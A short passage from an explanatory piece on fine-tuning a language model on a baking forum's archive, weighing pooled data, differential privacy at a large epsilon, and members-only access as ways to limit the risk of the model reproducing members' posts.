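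The forum could pool its archive with 60 similar ones, for a total of about 18,000 members, as many as the senders in the Enron experiment. The model would then learn how bakers in general write online, but not the style of this forum. Alternatively, the developer could fine-tune with noise at a large ε, such as 8 or more, and treat the result as an ordinary safeguard that needs testing. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that this would still weaken the average attack on a member.

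The developer could also train without differential privacy and let only the members use the model. Members can already read the archive, so a copied post would tell them little new unless its author had since deleted it.
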